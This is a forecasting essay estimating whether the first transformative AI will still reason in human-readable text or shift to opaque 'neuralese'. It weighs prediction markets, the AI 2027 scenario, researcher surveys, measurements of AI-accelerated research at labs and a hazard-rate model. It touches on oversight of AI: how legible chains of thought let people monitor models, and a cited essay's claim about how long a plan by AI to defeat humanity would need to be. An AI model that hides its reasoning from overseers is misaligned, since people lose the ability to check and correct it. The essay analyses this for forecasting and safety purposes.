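Bettors in the market closest to Roger's subject have mostly bet against text. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs until the end of 2030, stood at 86% in November 2025, with 20 traders. By February 2026, it had fallen to 70%, with 22 traders. About 2,200 mana had been traded, ten times as much as in Roger's market.

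Text could have a better than 30% chance even if this market's 70% chance of neuralese is right, because a model can meet the market's standard and still pass Roger's test. The market's creator plans to resolve it "yes" if people can't follow the thinking of a leading model that millions use. A model that thinks in a mixture of text, pictures and video would probably count, even if it never went 100,000 operations without a word. The model also doesn't have to be transformative, so one lab could release a neuralese model in 2030 after another lab's text-based system had crossed Roger's threshold in 2029. A chain of thought that training had turned into gibberish would count against text in both markets.

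The boundary is vague, as the market's creator conceded when a commenter asked about diffusion models. The creator will also probably defer to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. The question came from his list of predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, so the market may be judged by someone with a stake in the forecast.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional leading lab adopts latent reasoning in March 2027. The scenario's most powerful AI researchers come after this change, so its first transformative AI would fail Roger's test.

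Outsiders suspect that Astra is a looped model, which would be a much smaller step because a looped model still writes a token at the end of each forward pass. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a model that looped until it had solved the whole problem would work if a lab could train it, but labs currently can't. His reason is close to the one Roger gave in 2023, that transformers learned to think step by step partly from human writing.

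No leading lab has announced a model like the one in the scenario, but the prediction isn't wrong yet, because the fictional date is still three months away. The fictional lab also uses its model internally first, so outsiders might not hear of a real one in time.

### What researchers say when someone surveys them

The best-known survey result comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey's own phrase, quoted in Fortune (2025), is "scaling up current approaches", which doesn't mention language models.

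AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% came from about 150 to 260 people who had chosen the topic, rather than the 475 that Live Science reported.

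The phrase "current approaches" makes the answers hard to apply to Roger's question. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper from June 2026, treats a change as an evolution of the current paradigm if large research communities already pursue it, and expects some such changes to be necessary for human-level AI. Someone who holds this view could tell AAAI that scaling is not enough and still expect the first transformative AI to write out its reasoning.

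Some of the doubters may expect systems that are easier to read. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logical formulas. A language model that wrote formulas for a logic program to check would satisfy those respondents and could easily pass Roger's test.

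Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the report, gave Live Science a technical reason for doubt. Current methods train large "feedforward circuits", which he argues must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly. The objection applies most strongly to a single forward pass, and labs have since got around that limit by having models reason in writing.

Live Science presented the result in early 2025 as a sign of stagnation, noting that GPT-5 had still not been released. OpenAI released it later that year, and test scores have kept rising quickly. The academics' doubts about plain scaling could still be correct, since much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In November 2026, Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI had also concluded that scaling is hitting limits.

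The issue remains open in more recent work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the field's central disagreement is arguably whether scaling will be enough or AI needs fundamentally new approaches. Experts and successful forecasters answered questions in LEAP's spring 2026 wave about what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights contain no forecast about architecture. A survey asking AI researchers Roger's question directly would be cheap and more informative than any of these markets.

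### Forecasts by named people

In the 2023 essay on translucent thoughts, Roger estimated about a 20% chance that all the essay's hypotheses would hold if AGI arrived before 2030. The chance for the market's question could still be much higher, because the essay makes several claims at once, including one about how long a plan to defeat humanity would have to be. For example, three claims that each had a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones held, would all hold about 22% of the time. Roger also made the estimate before labs had trained models to write long chains of reasoning, the main development in text's favor since then.

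Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left" to find before AGI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He gives the other half to existing techniques with some innovation, and models built with those techniques reason in writing. The effect on text depends on which ideas are missing. Continual learning through weight updates would soon make a system fail Roger's test, while a better way to choose research directions might not change how a model writes.

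Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling ended around 2025 and AI is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. But the newsletter Transformer says language models are increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before a rival can overtake them, because labs are using them to speed up AI research.

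Altman is betting that a better architecture remains to be discovered, but he doesn't say that AGI requires one. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, nonetheless treats the bet as an admission that current methods won't reach AGI. In Marcus's own transcript, Altman recommends that people use AI to help look for the new architecture. If AI found it, a text-based system might already have crossed Roger's threshold by making the discovery.

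Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, contains the most explicit calculation. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting t more. Language models and transformers are nine years old, so they have a 75% chance of lasting another three years and a 50% chance of lasting another nine. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of being replaced within about five years. Alexander expects changes to come sooner than the rule implies, because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI will soon contribute to the research. He also thinks a lab could scale up a new paradigm quickly, because the computing power already exists.

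The rule's forecast depends heavily on which discovery one counts from. For transformers, it gives a 10% chance of replacement in the next year, at the top of the historical range. But Alexander, in his own list of landmark discoveries, dates chain of thought, as a way for models to use more computing power, to 2024. Counting from then, the rule gives written reasoning only a 50% chance of lasting until the end of 2028, and about a 3% chance of lasting until 2100. Two years is too short a record to support such a forecast, and the rule leaves out everything known about why labs use text.

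## How the date of transformative AI changes the probability

The question is whether the first transformative AI will still reason in text when it arrives. Labs have about two years to abandon text if it arrives at the start of 2029, and 44 years if it arrives at the start of 2071.

The probability of a text-based system is therefore a sum over possible dates:

P(text) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Each p is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a particular period, and the matching q is the chance that the first such system reasons in text if it arrives then. The simplest model for q assumes a constant hazard rate h for AI ceasing to reason in text. The probability that AI still reasons in text after t years is then e<sup>−ht</sup>. If h is 5% a year, this probability is 90% after 2 years, 64% after 9 and 11% after 44.

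The values of p must add up to 100%, so the formula leaves out futures in which transformative AI has not arrived by 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to 2027–30, 24% to 2031–40, 16% to 2041–2100 and 20% to no arrival by then. Dividing the first three figures by 0.8 gives 50%, 30% and 20%, and the formula then gives the chance that transformative AI is built mainly on text if it arrives by 2100. A bettor who expected Roger's market to resolve "no" if it doesn't arrive by then would have to multiply the result by 0.8.

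### How much faster AI research has become

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the best measurement so far. Four researchers from the evaluation group METR published it after spending 11 weeks at the company, and the blogger Zvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress has doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

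Faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Roger's threshold is 30 times as fast, which is about 17 times higher. At that threshold, 300 days of progress would take 10 days, compared with 167 days now. The speedup by Roger's measure is probably a little above 1.8, because Roger compares with labs that have only 2020-level AI, and AI already gave researchers some help in 2024 and 2025.

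The doubling may be too high. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In a post on OpenAI's latest models, Zvi notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index, so some of Anthropic's acceleration could be catching up. Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

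OpenAI measured a much smaller change in its own models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's data were richer than those in the public version of METR's report. The two results suggest that AI has made progress at the leading labs between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, so a further speed-up of at least 15-fold is still needed.

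### Why faster workers don't make an equally fast lab

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence about the company's pace, partly because employees gave them quickly in informal polls.

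Even if AI did make coding 12 times as fast, a lab might move only about twice as fast overall. Suppose coding takes up half of a 300-day project. The coding shrinks from 150 days to 12.5, but the other work still takes 150 days, so the project takes 162.5 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. To finish in 10 days, the lab would also have to fit in everything that AI has not sped up, including the wait for training runs to end.

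The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Its test is whether Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

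When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep coding agents for three months. By that estimate, 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, a factor of 1.7. The agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranges from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people, although according to the Russian report, some pretraining researchers developed a few of their ideas with Codex.

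This is far from 30-fold, but it has changed fast. In METR's experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may be larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most tended to drop out of the experiment.

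### OpenAI's "High" rating and its schedule

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Zvi quotes. OpenAI tested whether it could find out why real experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, cut the training time of a small language model, and improve a trained model within a fixed budget. These tests measure what the model can do when given a problem, but not how much faster the lab moves, so the rating can't be converted into a factor like Roger's.

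OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)). In April, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). He has since said that AI may help discover better pretraining methods as early as 2027.

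An automated researcher might still produce much less than a 30-fold acceleration. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters considered what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not. Some superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) were much more skeptical even of that.

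### Forecasts of the date

The earliest well-known forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Its members now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Zvi quotes it in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

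Such forecasts change quickly. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a median of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher until METR's report came out. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation, an earlier milestone, had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The AI Futures Project's August update contains a simple method that also roughly works for Roger's threshold. The method is to subtract one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo used a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

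Applied to the progress of a whole lab, with a target of 30, the method gives these dates:

| Speed-up in late 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR on Anthropic) | end of 2028 | late 2031 |
| 1.17 (from OpenAI's index) | end of 2029 | spring 2034 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point, but the evidence for it is weaker. The five-month estimate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees about coding. The doubling time may also lengthen once the remaining work is mostly things AI does badly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already visible. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that agents at OpenAI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests predicted.

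Older forecasts put the date decades later. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament on existential risk with 169 forecasters. They were asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of this by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these forecasts deserve little weight for this decade. They are more useful for showing what people expect if progress stalls.

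The tournament also shows how much the expected date depends on the definition. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor or would have transformed the world about as much. They gave 3.8% for transformative AI defined by world output growing more than 15% in a year. AI could reach Roger's threshold well before it meets either definition.

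### A worked example

This section uses illustrative weights for the date of transformative AI: 50% for 2027–30, 30% for 2031–40 and 20% for 2041–2100. These dates are later than the AI Futures Project expects and far earlier than the 2022 tournament forecast. The midpoints of the three periods are 2, 9 and 44 years away.

With a hazard of 5% a year, text has a 90% chance of lasting two years, a 64% chance of lasting nine and an 11% chance of lasting 44. Weighting these chances by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a total of 67%. With a hazard of 15%, the chances fall to 74%, 26% and almost zero, and the total falls to 45%. The table adds two other sets of dates and covers hazards from 3% to 15%, the range that the history of architectures suggests.

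| Yearly chance that text loses its place | Very early dates (80%, 15%, 5%) | Early dates (50%, 30%, 20%) | Late dates (10%, 30%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 88% | 75% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% | 67% | 35% |
| 10% | 72% | 53% | 21% |
| 15% | 63% | 45% | 15% |

Moving from the very early dates to the late ones lowers the probability by 40 to 51 percentage points, while moving from the lowest hazard to the highest lowers it by 25 to 33. So if the hazard is constant, the date matters more, and two people who agree completely about architectures can give probabilities on opposite sides of 50% because they expect different dates. The superforecasters' 2022 dates, adjusted for arrival by 2100, give about 20% with a 5% hazard.

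Using midpoints makes the results for late arrival slightly too low, because transformative AI is much more likely to be built mainly on text if it arrives in 2045 than in 2071. Spreading the probability of arrival evenly over each period raises the 35% estimate to 38%.

### If faster research also changes designs faster

A constant hazard assumes that labs change designs at the same pace however fast research goes. That assumption is weakest if transformative AI arrives early, because Roger's threshold can then be reached only if AI speeds up research enormously.

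On the fastest path above, the speed-up goes from 2 to 30 in two years, which adds up to about 19 years of progress at the old pace. If the hazard is 5% per year of progress, text has a 39% chance of surviving to the threshold, compared with 90% if the hazard is 5% per calendar year. At 15% per year of progress, the chance is 6%.

This probably exaggerates the danger to text. On that path, about nine of the 19 years of progress happen in the last five months, too late to affect the design of a large model already in training. If the design has to be settled five months before the threshold, text's chance of surviving rises to 62% with a 5% hazard and 23% with a 15% hazard. Much of the extra research might also be unrelated to architecture. If only a tenth of the extra progress led to new designs, the chance with a 5% hazard would be 83%.

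Nobody has measured how closely architectural change follows the pace of research, and for early dates this is the most important unknown. It can change the probability by 50 percentage points, while choosing a 15% hazard instead of 5% on a two-year horizon changes it by 16. Because of this uncertainty, a forecaster can't infer from short timelines alone that transformative AI will be built mainly on text.

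### Returns, definitions and linked causes

Text could also return after being replaced. A law might require readable reasoning, or a vector-based model might prove too hard to debug. MiniMax made a similar reversal when it went back to full attention. If text has a 2% chance of returning in each year after it is replaced, the probabilities with a 5% hazard rise from 67% to 72% for the early dates and from 35% to 48% for the late ones. The effect is small for the early dates because there is little time for text to be replaced and then return.

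The definition of "built mainly on text" affects the result by changing the hazard. If a system only has to write out a readable chain of thought, regardless of any vectors passing alongside it, the hazard might be 3% a year or less. If people must be able to follow a leading model's thinking, the hazard could be much higher. The market price in February implied a 70% chance of "neuralese" by the end of 2030, or a hazard of about 30% a year over the remaining four years. That hazard would lower the early-date result to 29%.

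The same cause can also affect both when transformative AI arrives and whether it uses text. If it has not arrived by 2040, one likely reason is that systems reasoning in text hit a limit, and then the system that succeeds is less likely to use text than the hazard alone implies. An early arrival could also come from an advance that does not rely on text. Suppose that in a third of the futures where transformative AI arrives by 2030, the missing piece is continual learning through weight updates, which would fail Roger's test within one task. Then the chance of text in those years could be no higher than 67%, whatever the hazard. Together, these effects would lower the whole forecast, most of all for anyone who thinks present methods lack something essential.

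A deliberate slowdown would make text less likely if labs stopped scaling but kept experimenting with designs. Transformative AI would arrive later, leaving more time for a design that doesn't rely on text to replace those that do. To avoid this, an agreement to slow down would also have to restrict opaque designs.

### What would move the forecast

New measurements of research speed should come soon. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If labs measured a fourfold speed-up by the end of 2027, the very early dates would look much more reasonable, which would raise the probability by 16 points, assuming a constant 5% hazard. The speed-up would raise the probability less, or even lower it, if new designs were also arriving four times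 as fast. It would therefore help to know whether the ideas behind the next models came from AI and whether they concerned architecture.

If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the probability that it will be built mainly on text falls, even if every leading system still reasons in words. The illustrative weights on the two later periods become 60% and 40%, and the midpoints of those periods are 5 and 40 years away. With a 5% annual hazard, the forecast falls from 67% to 52%.

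News about a single model could change the probability more than any of this. The calculation starts at nearly 100%, on the assumption that today's leading systems pass Roger's test. If OpenAI revealed that Astra carries vectors from token to token, or if a lab released an agent that updates its weights during a job, the starting probability would drop to the chance that such a design fails to spread or that labs later abandon it.
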